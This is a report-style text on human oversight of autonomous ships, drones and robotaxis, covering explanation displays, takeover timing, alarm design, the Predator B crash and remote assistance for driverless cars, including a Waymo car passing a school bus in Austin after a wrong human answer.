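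The officers rated the explanations useful, but were less certain that they contained enough information for a decision. Their answers also suggested a higher workload. One officer ignored the explanations in a simple encounter because the track on the chart was clear enough, while another expected them to speed up reactions in complex traffic. Jose and colleagues suggest showing explanations on request. The study had only four participants and didn't test them without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations improved anyone's decisions. The simulated system also knew the exact position of every vessel, so the officers never had to notice one it had missed.

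Results from other kinds of work suggest that showing operators what the automation is doing may not always help. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on controlling an industrial plant. In the first two, people performed better when the display showed what the automation of individual components was doing. The third tested automation that carried out whole procedures, and the benefit did not appear. A system that plans and makes a ship's manoeuvres seems closer to the automation in the third experiment.

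### Why more transparency can do harm

The review by Zhang and colleagues broadly favours transparency. It covers 100 studies of autonomous ships and finds that unsafe actions by operators are concentrated in handovers and emergencies, when operators have the least time to read. The review therefore proposes displays that estimate the operator's state and adjust what they explain and when. This could reduce overload, but the added software may misjudge the operator's state and, for instance, hide an explanation from someone who looks busy but is confused. Not all 100 studies tested transparency, since a study could qualify by dealing with trust, interface design or governance.

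Transparency can also lead to misplaced trust. Trust is well calibrated when an operator relies on the machine when it is reliable and checks it when it is not, so raising trust is a poor goal in itself. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) examines how well calibrated people's trust was, along with their response time and workload, in an experiment where a software agent helped them defend a simulated base with a team of different vehicles.

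Calibration gets harder as machines improve. Saghafian and colleagues describe what Mica Endsley calls the automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation, the less attention people give it and the less able they are to step in when it fails. A fluent explanation or a confidence percentage may make this worse by giving the operator a reason to stop looking. If a machine reports 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time, the figure will mislead an operator who trusts it. Designers can check such figures against past cases, but they learn little this way about situations unlike those cases.

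An explanation may also fail to match the real cause of the machine's behaviour. The planner in the study by Jose and colleagues adds up explicit costs, so an explanation can come straight from the calculation, even if it omits part of it. Cruise's software used a deep-learning model, which has no such list of reasons, to predict how people and vehicles would move. Designers can add a second program that produces plausible reasons for such a model's output, but those reasons may have little to do with how the model reached it.

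An explanation can accurately report the software's conclusions and still be wrong about the world. If the Cruise car had told an operator that there was an object to its left, that it had been hit from the side and that it planned to pull over, the explanation would have matched the software's conclusions and the plan would have looked sensible. To find out that those conclusions were false, the operator would have needed other information, such as the picture from the left camera.

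This is the main argument for giving operators raw data beside the machine's interpretation. Operators need to be able to see the video without boxes or labels. Even that video is only partly independent, because fog or dirt on the lens affects both the software and the operator. Sound, radar and reports from people at the scene are more independent of the camera. The resistance that the Cruise car's wheels met was evidence of this kind, because a side impact did not explain it. Software could look for such contradictions and alert the operator, which would be more practical than expecting someone to study nine camera views after every bump.

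### A screen for a ship meeting a ferry

Suppose an autonomous ship is heading due north at 12 knots when a ferry approaches from its right, heading west at the same speed. The display that Jose and colleagues built is a good starting point. It has a map with the planned, proposed and alternative tracks, a table of courses and speeds, short explanations and a list of nearby vessels. It lacks the electronic chart, radar plotting information and live video that a navigator would normally expect. The table below adds these, along with fields for mode and uncertainty. Distances are in nautical miles, and the figures ignore the time the ship takes to turn.

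| Field | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Who is steering | The automation, which will turn in 3 minutes unless the operator stops it |
| Detected | Ferry 4.4 miles away at 043°, course 270°, 12 knots; radar, identity signal and camera agree |
| If nobody acts | The vessels pass 0.14 miles apart in 15½ minutes |
| Rule | The ferry is on the right, so this ship gives way |
| Plan | Turn right to 030°, keep to 12 knots and pass behind the ferry |
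| Expected result | The vessels pass 1.05 miles apart, or 0.9 to 1.2 if the ferry's speed is off by a knot |
| Why not a smaller turn? | At 015° the vessels would pass only 0.6 miles apart |
| Not included in the plan | Unidentified radar echo 1.5 miles away at 019° |
| Chart | All three tracks, water depths and the unidentified echo |
| Raw data | Unlabelled camera and radar pictures, each with its age in seconds |
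| If the link fails | The ship makes the turn, then returns to its route when the ferry is clear |

The first field guards against mode confusion. The comparison with a smaller turn is there because the officers in the study wanted to see alternatives with different passing distances. One of them thought options for slowing down were unnecessary, since ships rarely slow down to avoid each other.

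In this example, the plan deals well with the ferry, and every explanation of it is correct. The most important field is the one for the echo, which the plan doesn't take into account. On its present course, the ship would pass half a mile from the echo, but after the turn it would head almost straight for the echo. The operator has three minutes before the turn to check the camera picture to see whether the echo is a kayak. If nobody looks, the ship will reach the echo about five minutes after turning.

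## How does an operator take over a situation already under way?

An operator who has three minutes to check a radar echo may have spent the previous hour on another ship. Before deciding anything, the operator has to find out where this ship is, what traffic is around it and what its software is about to do. Researchers describe an operator who has not followed events and has no current picture of them as "out of the loop". In a takeover, control passes from the machine to a person, or from one person or station to another. The takeover goes badly if the new operator acts before building that picture or builds it too late.

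The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why better automation can make taking over harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who therefore gets the hardest cases. Otherwise, the operator mostly watches a system that nearly always works, which people do badly, and loses manual skills through lack of use. When the operator has to take over, something unusual has probably gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than someone who does the job by hand every day. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely requires intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

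In 2009, an Air France crew had to take over from the autopilot above the South Atlantic when ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Critics blamed a loss of basic flying skill, but the displays were also hard to interpret, and the accident does not show how much each factor contributed.

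In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe (2023) doubts that operators who lost the skill of manoeuvring a ship long ago could control one fully by hand. He suggests that they set a heading and speed or drag points on the planned route, and keep a joystick for emergencies. They would then need less skill with the controls, but they would still have to understand the traffic.

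### Time to act and time to understand

A driver can take the steering wheel long before knowing where to steer. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, define takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually detect this input when the wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10%. This measures when the driver acted, but not whether the action was right. *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (2021) cites some evidence from eye movements that drivers who have already taken control need more time to notice everything relevant around them.

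A commonly cited range for drivers inside cars is 2 to 26 seconds. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) describes the experiment behind it, in which 26 drivers in a simulator either monitored the automation or read a newspaper until the car prompted them to take control. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Drivers with a newspaper were slower, and their times varied more. Nothing urgent was happening, so the slowest drivers could need much less time in an emergency.

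Average takeover times are much shorter. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 520 takeover cases with an overall average of 2.72 seconds, though the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. They calculate an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, but those drivers were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road. Traffic also affects takeover time. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with no other task averaged 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in dense traffic.

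Most drivers respond to a takeover request fairly quickly, but a few take far longer, so a car that allows only the average time gives the slower drivers too little. Allowing more time generally improves the takeover, but if the request comes very early, the driver may see no reason for it and ignore it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long the particular driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer. They describe the relationship between the time allowed and the quality of the takeover only qualitatively, so it does not show how large the buffer should be.

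### What changes when the operator is elsewhere

When an alert arrives, a remote operator may not know the car's location or speed and has to learn both from a screen, whereas a driver inside already knows which car needs help and has felt it move. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) cites earlier research in which observers relying on remote video did poorly at orienting themselves and identifying objects.

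A driverless car can compensate for the time an operator needs to take over by stopping first. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a takeover process based on interviews with experts. The car alerts the operator while bringing itself to a safe state, and the operator takes over only once it has reached that state. If the car has stopped somewhere safe, it hardly matters whether the operator takes 2 seconds or 26. Takeover time is critical for machines that must keep moving and for cars that stop in dangerous places.

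Operators have more time to take over a ship than a car, but they may still have little. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), 32 people supervised simulated vessels. Each participant faced two critical events and had either 20 or 60 seconds to deal with each. In the first, the automation detected the problem and handed over control, while in the second, the participant had to notice the problem and take over.

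Participants did worse with 20 seconds available than with 60, with three vessels than with one, and without a decision support system. Watching for 30 minutes rather than 5 affected their boredom but had only minor effects on performance. Half an hour may be too short for the problem Bainbridge described to appear, since a working shift lasts hours and skills fade over months.

The experiment also compared navigators with video gamers, and neither group did better overall. This suggests that some gaming skills transfer to remote operation, but a short simulated emergency cannot show whether a gamer would recognise a rare fault or know what another ship's captain is likely to do.

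*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) used a simulation based on a real autonomous ferry. It found that available time had the largest effect on takeover performance, followed by task complexity and whether the operator was warned beforehand. Boredom mattered only in combination with available time. The two papers share several authors and examine nearly the same factors, so they may draw on the same experiment and should not count as independent confirmation.

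Captains on ordinary ships face a similar takeover when a junior officer calls them to the bridge. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 47 master mariners about such calls. On average, the captains estimated that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. A few gave estimates as high as 10 minutes. More experienced captains did not report shorter times.

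For the most stressful call they could remember, the captains surveyed reported needing an average of 3.1 minutes and having 8.1 minutes available. The average margin of five minutes does not show how little time there was in the tightest cases. The survey also relies on memory, and captains who lost a ship because they arrived too late may be less likely to answer it. An operator ashore does not have to walk to the bridge, but lacks the captain's knowledge of the voyage and has nobody on the bridge to explain what is happening.

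### The steps of a takeover

The table divides a takeover into seven steps and shows what the operator needs at each one.

| Step | Information the operator needs | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | How serious the problem is and how much time is left | The same tone sounds for every fault |
| Identify the machine | Its name, position and current task | The operator opens the display for another ship |
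| Grasp the situation | What has changed, what the machine has detected and plans to do, and unprocessed video or radar | The operator accepts a wrong summary |
| Decide | The options, their likely results and the deadline for each | The best option expires while the operator compares them |
| Confirm who has control | Which person and station can send commands, and whether the settings match | Two people give orders, or nobody does |
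| Act | Proof that the command arrived and that the machine is responding | The operator sends it again because the response is slow |
| Hand back | Whether the machine can continue safely and has accepted control | The operator leaves while the machine waits for orders |

In the fifth step, the control centre's software has to assign control to someone. This step is easy to overlook because a driver who grips a steering wheel usually gets control immediately. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* leaves open whether the operator should request control or the vehicle should switch to remote operation automatically and wait for commands. A stationary car can safely wait, but an automatic switch on a moving ship could leave nobody in control if the operator has not noticed the alert. The ship's automation should therefore keep steering until a named person accepts control.

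Handing control back to the car also needs care, because the original problem may recur a few metres further on. In the process based on the expert interviews, the operator watches the car drive itself for a while, ready to intervene, before disconnecting.

### Alarms

A single fault can set off many alarms. If a generator fails, for example, the pumps, cooling and navigation equipment that depend on it may each report a fault. An alarm flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than the operator can read and deal with them. Standards for industrial plants, including ISA-18.2 in the United States and the international IEC 62682, use more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator as a benchmark for a flood. They also reserve the word "alarm" for conditions that need a timely response from the operator, so other messages belong in a log.

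A 2010 standard from the International Maritime Organization ranks alerts on a ship's bridge as emergency alarms, alarms, warnings or cautions, according to how urgently the crew must respond. This works for the crew of one ship, but an operator watching six ships also needs a ranking across all of them. If each ship produces two alarms in ten minutes, no ship is close to the industrial benchmark for an alarm flood, but the operator has twelve alarms to deal with.

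Ranking should account for both the possible harm and the time left to prevent it. A ship that will run aground in six minutes should rank above a small leak that will flood a compartment in six hours. Grouping puts the alarms from one fault under a single heading, ideally with the cause first. But the software may identify the wrong cause or hide a second fault among the effects of the first, so the operator should be able to open the group and see every alarm in order.

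Alarms that keep clearing by themselves are also a problem. On the morning of 23 March 2019, the four generators on the cruise ship Viking Sky set off 18 alarms for low lubricating oil in four hours. According to Porathe, the crew acknowledged each one, and each cleared within seconds. That afternoon, in a storm off the Norwegian coast, automatic protection shut down the generators and the ship lost all propulsion with 1,373 people on board. It drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding before the crew restored power.

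Porathe mainly criticises the automation for stopping the engines to protect them without taking into account the danger to the ship of losing them there. Grouping the alarms better might also have helped hours earlier. One message that all four generators were repeatedly low on oil, with a storm ahead, would have been harder to dismiss than 18 brief alarms.

In the survey by Wróbel and colleagues, 37 captains described their most stressful call to the bridge. Of these, 27 rated the officer's handover as effective, while 18 rated the bridge's alarms and messages as effective and 11 rated them as ineffective. An officer can mention that a fishing boat has been behaving oddly for ten minutes, which the alarms may not cover. An uncrewed ship has no officer aboard to tell the control centre such things.

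Sending every alarm ashore is therefore not enough. *Concept of an Alert Management System for Remote-Controlled Inland Shipping Vessels* deals with making a barge's alerts accessible to the remote operator, but someone still has to decide which alerts should interrupt the operator. After conflicts between robots and people using the lifts at St. Olav's Hospital, Johnsen and colleagues recommended a risk analysis and an alarm strategy for this purpose.

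### Porathe's quick-orientation display

Porathe has proposed a "quickly getting into the loop display" for operators who are called away from other work by an alarm. *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* describes it as a screen that appears automatically during an alarm. It shows only the most critical information, so the operator does not have to search through the normal displays.

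In Porathe's example, another ship is approaching from the left and should give way. An orange border shows that this is a warning and that the operator does not have to act. An icon shows the angle at which the other ship would appear from the bridge. Shrinking red pie charts show the time left before the automation manoeuvres on its own. The screen also shows the weather, the light, the automation's analysis and its recommended action. The operator can choose another route with a click or, as a last resort, take manual control.

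In a case like the Viking Sky, one option would be to delay the engine shutdown while continuing to monitor the oil pressure and cylinder temperatures. Porathe insists that the automation should never simply hand control of the ship to an unprepared operator.

The countdown is probably the display's most useful feature, since it shows the operator whether to use the next minute to check the camera or to act. The main weakness is that the automation determines what counts as critical. If it misclassifies the situation, the display will present a wrong assessment in a form that is quick and easy to read. Porathe acknowledges that correct classification will not always be possible.

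Porathe presents the display as a concept, with a sketch and some design guidelines, but reports no test of it. The benefit that Veitch and colleagues found from decision support is encouraging but is not evidence for this design. A proper test would call operators away from another task, give some the quick display and others the normal screens, and include cases in which the automation's analysis is wrong. It should measure how long operators take to understand the situation correctly as well as how soon they act.

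### A time budget for one encounter

Porathe asks whether an operator needs six seconds or six minutes to take over, and answers that it depends on how complex the situation is and what the operator was doing before. He suggests giving operators "readiness levels", each with a maximum response time that the ship's automation can plan around.

The ship that is about to turn towards an unidentified radar echo is an example of such a budget. It will turn 3 minutes after the alert and, at 12 knots, reach the echo 4 minutes and 45 seconds later if the echo is not moving. If the ship must begin to avoid the echo at least half a mile away, a distance it covers in 2½ minutes, the last safe moment to act is 5 minutes and 15 seconds after the alert. The times in the table are assumed for illustration.

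| Step | Operator already watching this ship | Operator busy with another ship |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 5 s | 30 s |
| Identify the ship | 5 s | 20 s |
| Understand the traffic and check the camera | 40 s | 2 min |
| Decide | 20 s | 40 s |
| Confirm control | 10 s | 10 s |
| Send the command and see the ship respond | 10 s | 10 s |
| **Total** | **1 min 30 s** | **3 min 50 s** |
| **Time left before the last safe moment** | **3 min 45 s** | **1 min 25 s** |

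The operator who was already watching can stop the turn before it begins. The busy operator is 50 seconds too late to do that but can still correct the course in time. If that operator needs four minutes to understand the traffic instead of two, the command comes 35 seconds too late. A time budget based on an average operator could therefore seem sufficient but be too short for a slow one.

The centre could alert the operator sooner, but the software would then have less information about the echo and raise more false alarms. Slowing the ship would also give the operator more time, but would change how it meets the ferry. The critical window in the experiment by Veitch and colleagues was at most a minute, which is too short for the busy operator in this example. A ship in such close quarters needs an operator who is already following it.

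### Handing over between people and stations

Control also passes between people when nothing is wrong. At a shift change, the outgoing operator may know things that no display shows, such as which alarm has been unreliable all night. Barthelsson and Sagefjord (2017), in *Autonomous ships and the operator's role in a Shore Control Centre*, suggest modelling control centre routines on those established on a ship's bridge. Under international watchkeeping rules, an officer who is manoeuvring to avoid a hazard must finish before handing over the watch. A control centre could adopt this rule directly.

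A handover also gives a second person the chance to find an error, as when the relieving drone crew noticed that the route planned for a lost link passed through terrain. But each handover can cause a misunderstanding, and a long drone flight may involve several handovers.

Control of a drone can also pass from one station to another, and Hobbs describes three ways this can happen. Control can switch instantly. The new station can connect before the old one disconnects, in which case both can briefly send commands and the pilots must agree who will do so. Or the old station can disconnect first, leaving a gap of several seconds or more in which nobody can command the aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration has said it will not accept such a gap in future civil operations.

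The settings at the two stations must also match. A pilot told Hobbs about a transfer during ground checks. The first station had the engine at idle and the parking brake on, while the second had the power at 80% and the brake off. When control switched, the engine revved and the aircraft jumped its chocks.

### The Predator B accident near Nogales

A similar mismatch caused a Predator B drone to lose engine power over Arizona on 25 April 2006. US Customs and Border Protection owned the aircraft, and a pilot employed by its manufacturer, General Atomics, was flying it along the Mexican border at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US transport accident investigator, describes the flight in its *Brief of Accident* (2007) and the design faults in a *Safety Recommendation* (2007).

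The control station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. Each had a "condition lever", whose function depended on which console was controlling the aircraft.

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console operating the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
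| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle. This was harmless while they were operating the camera, but if the pilot took control from that console without moving the lever, the engine would stop.

The pilot began his second turn at the controls at 3:00 a.m., after what he called a normal briefing. Later, the lower screen on his console went blank, then came back with frozen data. The station's log showed 16 such lockups since December. The pilot decided to move to the camera operator's console, and the camera operator left the room.

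The checklist required the pilot to match the levers before the switch, with a pilot in each seat. He told investigators that he was in a hurry and did not use the checklist. He had only 27 hours on the Predator B. Most of his drone experience was on the Predator A, which has no lever to match, and he had not completed the handover parts of his training. Customs and Border Protection had approved him to fly only with an instructor in the station, but the instructor was in another building.

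Control switched at 3:32:57, and the engine lost its fuel. Four seconds later, an engine warning appeared on a lower display, among several other highlighted warnings that the system did not rank. The upper display at that console did not show engine data, because camera operators did not need it. A warning tone sounded, but it was the same for every fault, and a technician thought it meant the satellite link had failed.

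The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why, and thought the second console might have frozen too. The crew switched off the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would start its lost-link plan, which called for a climb. Without engine power, it could only glide down, and it soon dropped out of radio range. To save its battery, it had shut off the backup satellite link, which the automatic restart system needed. When the instructor arrived, he saw that the controls were in the wrong positions, but by then the crew had lost contact with the aircraft. It crashed within 100 yards of a house, without injuring anyone.

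The second console had been working all along. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. He had about two minutes after the switch before all data from the aircraft stopped. He acted promptly at each step without understanding what had happened to the engine, and cutting the link removed his best chance of correcting the mistake.

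The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor. It listed the unresolved lockups, inadequate maintenance and weak oversight as contributing factors. The design had already caused trouble in 2004, when the engine of a very similar Coast Guard drone stopped after its crew switched positions, although that crew restarted it. The NTSB therefore called for changes to prevent accidental shutdowns, and for distinct warnings ranked by urgency.

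After the accident, somebody proposed that the station should block a transfer when the levers disagree, but the NTSB did not receive enough detail to assess the change. Such a block would protect a pilot who forgets the checklist. But a frozen console may be unable to report its lever positions, and a strict block could then stop the pilot from moving control away from the failed console. The station could instead compare the new console's levers with the last settings the aircraft confirmed, and warn the pilot before the transfer if it would stop the engine.

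## What goes wrong when a vehicle asks a person for advice?

When a robotaxi asks a person for advice, its own software stays in control throughout, which avoids the kind of transfer that stopped the Predator B's engine. But the person still joins after the situation has begun and sees it only on a screen. In letters to Senator Markey in early 2026, seven American companies explained how this works, and a case in Austin, Texas, shows what can happen when the person's answer is wrong.

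### One request, step by step

A vehicle usually sends a request when its software comes across something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure. According to Waymo's letter, its cars also send requests as an extra check when the software could confidently carry on. Some requests have little to do with traffic, such as whether the car is clean.

The reasons vehicles ask for advice change as the software improves. At Motional, about 90% of requests in 2022 were about getting round unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. These are shares of all requests, so they don't show whether Motional's cars ask less often.

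A car that does not detect that it is in difficulty, like the confused vehicle Koopman describes, will not ask for advice. In *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, the journalist Junko Yoshida describes a Tesla robotaxi that drove into a construction zone in Austin and got stuck, so the passenger had to call for help. The car took about four minutes to get out, while the workers moved their heavy machines aside.

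Software at the control centre then assigns the request to someone. Waymo matches it with a free agent certified for that type of question. Tesla's operators watch a queue and cannot connect to a car at will.

Agents receive different information at different companies. Zoox's staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and see the car's planned actions. Motional's cars send a description of the situation and a proposed plan, and its agents can use the outside cameras and sensors. Those agents get no pictures or sound from the cabin, which protects passengers' privacy but means a passenger cannot warn the agent directly.

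The person may answer with a single word, an approval or a path. A Motional agent might suggest two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pick-up area. May Mobility's agents can approve a move outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour.

Finally, the car checks the answer. May Mobility's software can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. Motional's software checks the surroundings again when the car is about to move and keeps it stopped if something is in the way. Nuro's software overrides input that could create a risk. All seven companies gave Markey some assurance of this kind.

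### Who may move the car?

The companies differ more in what they let a person do when advice is not enough.

| Company | What the agent can do | Can the agent move the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | No |
| May Mobility | Approve the vehicle's proposal or suggest another | No |
| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest a path or tell the car to stop somewhere safe | No |
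| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | No |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or destination, lock doors, restart systems | Yes, by short nudges or by driving at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Only by a prompt to creep forward at 2 mph |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | No |

Tesla's letter is inconsistent about when remote driving can begin. One passage allows an operator to take control at 2 mph or less, while another requires the car to be stationary. The car checks the quality of the connection and the health of its systems before it accepts a command. Tesla classes the nudge, a short, slow movement forwards or backwards, as an ordinary command, not as remote driving.

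Waymo likewise says that it has never used remote driving, and does not count its 2 mph prompt as an exception. Under Shi and colleagues' distinction, the prompt would count as remote driving if the car only carries out the movement rather than planning it. With the speed and steering angle fixed, the car seems to have little left to plan. The low speed and the restriction to a specially trained team probably matter more for safety than whether the prompt is called remote driving.

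### The school bus in Austin

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was heading east on East Oltorf Street in Austin. A school bus coming the other way had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers approaching such a bus to stop and stay stopped. It was daylight, and the weather was clear.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in which remote assistance gave a Waymo car the wrong answer. The car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove past before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms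 were still out, and the car behind did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain why the agent answered "No" or describe what was on the agent's screen. Four drivers had just passed the bus as if its signals were off, which may have influenced the agent. The Board had not announced a probable cause by September 2026. It is also examining an incident two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route, and Audacy, a radio company, reports that the Board has added another incident from 25 March.

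Markey's office asked whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow link had shown the agent an outdated picture. Neither explanation looks likely. The agent worked in Michigan, while Waymo's agents without American licences work in the Philippines. The car had already stopped for the bus when it sent its question, and the stop arms were still out when it drove on, so a delay of a fraction of a second would not have changed the answer from "yes" to "no".

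Waymo's cars had passed school buses before, for a different reason. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Waymo traces the earlier cases to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then drove on because the software calculated that they were in its way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations from this fault. By 17 November it had updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying still for a school bus took priority over getting out of its way.

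The wrong answer on East Oltorf Street came two months after that update. NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. It is not yet clear how many of the later incidents involved a person's answer.

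### Does the car reject unsafe advice?

Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on the companies' assurances. It does, but more for some kinds of advice than for others. A car can check a suggested path for itself, as Waymo's did when it waited for the cyclist. In Austin, the agent interpreted signals for the car instead of suggesting a path. The lane ahead was free, so a check for collisions would have found nothing wrong. The car had asked for a person's judgement of the signals, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

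Waymo says it confirms in every software release that its cars refuse unsafe paths. Such a test would not necessarily show how a car responds to a false statement about a school bus.

Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes an earlier case that follows the same pattern. In January 2024, a Waymo car went through a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, presumably in reaction to the car, but no injuries were reported.

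Two cases are too few to show how often cars follow wrong advice. None of the seven letters states how often a car has rejected an answer, or how often it should have. Companies could find out by deliberately giving cars wrong answers in simulation and counting how many they act on.

### Where advice fails, and what might help

The question in Austin was badly framed because it combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and a "no" could refer to either. It also did not state that the car would drive past the bus if the agent said "no". A better prompt would include only the question about the signals and show what the car will do after each answer.

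The car could also read the answer back before moving, for instance by displaying "Signals off: passing the bus in three seconds" beside a cancel button. Pilots repeat air traffic controllers' instructions for much the same reason. The Global Hawk case offers some indirect support, since the crew might have caught the taxi speed of 155 knots if the station had displayed it. But read-back mainly catches slips and misunderstandings, and an agent who has misread the picture will probably confirm the mistake.

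**Too narrow a view** can make even a clear question impossible to answer. A still picture may show a flashing light while it is off, and a lorry may block one camera's view of the stop arm. Sending a short clip from several cameras by default would help with both problems. The experiments with extra camera views support this, but the extra video takes up network capacity.

The agent also needs a way to answer "cannot tell", after which the car would stay where it is or ask someone else. Motional has supervisors on site for difficult cases, but none of the letters mentions a "cannot tell" option on the agent's screen. Waymo and Motional both measure how quickly agents deal with requests, and Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, until the agent has retrained. An agent under that pressure may guess instead of answering "cannot tell", so using the option should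 not count against the agent.

A second opinion can help catch a plainly wrong answer. If each agent got one question in 1,000 wrong and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong about once in a million questions. In practice they would look at the same pictures and make some of the same mistakes, so the benefit would be much smaller. Giving the second agent a different camera view and hiding the first agent's answer would keep their judgements more independent.

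A second check takes time and staff, so it makes most sense for answers that let a car pass a school bus, a red light or an emergency scene. A single vote to stay put should keep the car stopped. The evidence for this comes mostly from other settings, such as handovers between drone crews.

**An operator's advice can be out of date by the time it reaches the vehicle.** Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) describes a Waymo operator who told a car to turn left when the light was yellow in the video but already red at the junction. This may be the same event as Koopman's red-light case. If so, the operator's mistake was to rely on out-of-date video, and better training alone would not have prevented it. The article also reports that Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University who studied drone operators as a doctoral student, sees companies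 repeating the military's early mistakes.

Queues of requests cause longer delays. When a power cut turned off traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat the dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes asked for confirmation. Smith points out that if requests exceed the staff's capacity, a poor design can make the delays grow out of control. Stranded robotaxis also blocked one another, so the order in which agents dealt with them could matter.

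The faster the subject of an answer can change, the sooner the answer should expire. A report that a road is closed may hold for an hour, while a report of a traffic light's colour may be out of date within a second. If the traffic light is working, the car should also confirm the colour itself just before entering the junction, and wait if it cannot.

A vehicle that accepts an agent's answer without checking it needs a built-in limit that no agent can override. For a school bus, the software could require the car to stay put until the stop arms go in or the bus leaves. The wait would usually be short, but if a bus broke down with its lights stuck on, someone would have to come to the scene.

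The speed caps at Tesla and Waymo are limits of this sort, and they work without the car understanding the scene. A rule about school buses works only when the software recognises the bus and its signals, and the incidents after Waymo's update suggest this is hard to guarantee. A broader limit would keep the cars away from schools at certain hours. According to the Texas Tribune (2026), the Austin school district asked Waymo to pause operations at pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo refused.

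After a collision, the best limit may be Koopman's proposal, made after the Cruise crash, that the car must wait for a person. Waymo told Markey that its cars pull over after a collision with or without an agent's confirmation. Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian while trying to pull over. Waymo's practice seems to have been more careful in January 2026, when one of its cars hit a child in Santa Monica, California. The child reported minor injuries. The NTSB reports that the car stopped in its lane, and that an agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

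### Who answers the questions?

The investigation also asked where agents work and what qualifies them.

| Company | Where the agents work | Driving licence | Shift described in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | American | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | Michigan | American | 7¾ hours |
| Motional | Nevada | American, with a few exceptions for disability | Not given |
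| Nuro | United States | American | Not given |
| Tesla | Texas and California | American, held for at least 3 years | 7½ hours of active work |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | American or Philippine | About 9 hours |
| Zoox | United States | American | Not given |

Waymo is the only company with agents abroad, and about half of its agents work there. Markey's office objects that a foreign licence test doesn't cover American road rules and that overseas centres may be subject to foreign data laws. The concern is bipartisan. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Buddy Carter, a Republican in the House of Representatives, asked the Transportation Department to investigate the Philippine centres.

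Waymo replies that it trains these agents in local American road rules, requires upper-intermediate English and gives the most complex tasks only to staff in the United States. The agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, so being based in the United States does not prevent such errors. But one case doesn't show whether US-based agents make fewer errors than those abroad. Waymo could settle the question by publishing error rates for each centre, adjusted for the type of request.

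Licences are a crude measure of competence. Aurora runs heavy trucks but requires its remote staff to hold only a basic licence, although some used to drive trucks commercially. Koopman wants remote staff to hold a licence for the type of vehicle they help. Training for the particular question probably matters more, and the companies describe quite different programmes. Motional's takes about 60 days. Waymo tests agents separately on each type of request, partly with recordings of real events, and makes them recertify every six months.

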